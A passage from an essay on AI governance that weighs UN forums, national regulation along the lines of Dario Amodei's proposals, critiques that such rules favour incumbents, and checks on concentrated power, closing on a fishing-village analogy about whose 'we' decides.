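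International bodies mainly address who is included in the "we". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) covers a speech by Guterres to the Security Council. He described the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence. "We must use them to build effective cooperation," he said. Common evidence would help governments that have the same priorities but disagree about facts, though it would not bring together governments that want different things.

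These bodies have little ability to act. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* reports that the Barbados summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules. It also cites a UN official's figures that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond when something goes wrong, while low-income countries have six. A country with no such team could have a seat at every meeting and still be helpless during an attack. President Macron of France suggested giving international principles more force by making access to markets conditional on agreeing to them, but that force would come from whoever controls the large markets.

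National regulators can demand documents and fine companies, and under Amodei's proposal they could stop a training run. A rule that binds every American company would also remove the employees' fear of slowing down alone, at least with respect to American rivals. However, national regulators represent only their own country, and the boundary problem also arises within it. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed. The companies would prefer one set of rules, and a strict rule in California would change what people in Ohio can buy, though they have no vote in California.

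It is also unclear whose values a regulator would serve. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that rules on pacing would protect large companies such as Anthropic, since newcomers could not afford to comply. Amodei would apply his rules only to the leading companies, which partly answers the objection, but a newcomer that caught up would face them too. The objection is a reason to watch who writes the thresholds, but it doesn't show that there should be no thresholds, because a rule that benefits incumbents can also protect the public.

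Another approach is to limit how much power any single group can have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei called AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He doubts that very capable AI can safely be entrusted entirely to either companies or governments. His suggestions include letting courts switch off autonomous weapons, and ensuring that anyone facing government action has an AI at least as capable as the one the government uses against them. Anthropic has also set up an independent trust to hold the company to its mission.

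Such limits reduce the damage if the wrong "we" is in charge, but they don't close any of the gaps. People would still want different things, and the same people would take part in the decisions. Some limits even make it harder to act, since a group that needs others' consent is slower in an emergency. Limits are still useful while the boundary problem is unsolved, provided that outsiders can rely on them too, but most of Amodei's protect people from their own government. In the bay, the town and the village could agree that neither will ever take more than half of the herring. Aino would still have no vote in the town, but she would depend much less on what Ruth meant by "we".
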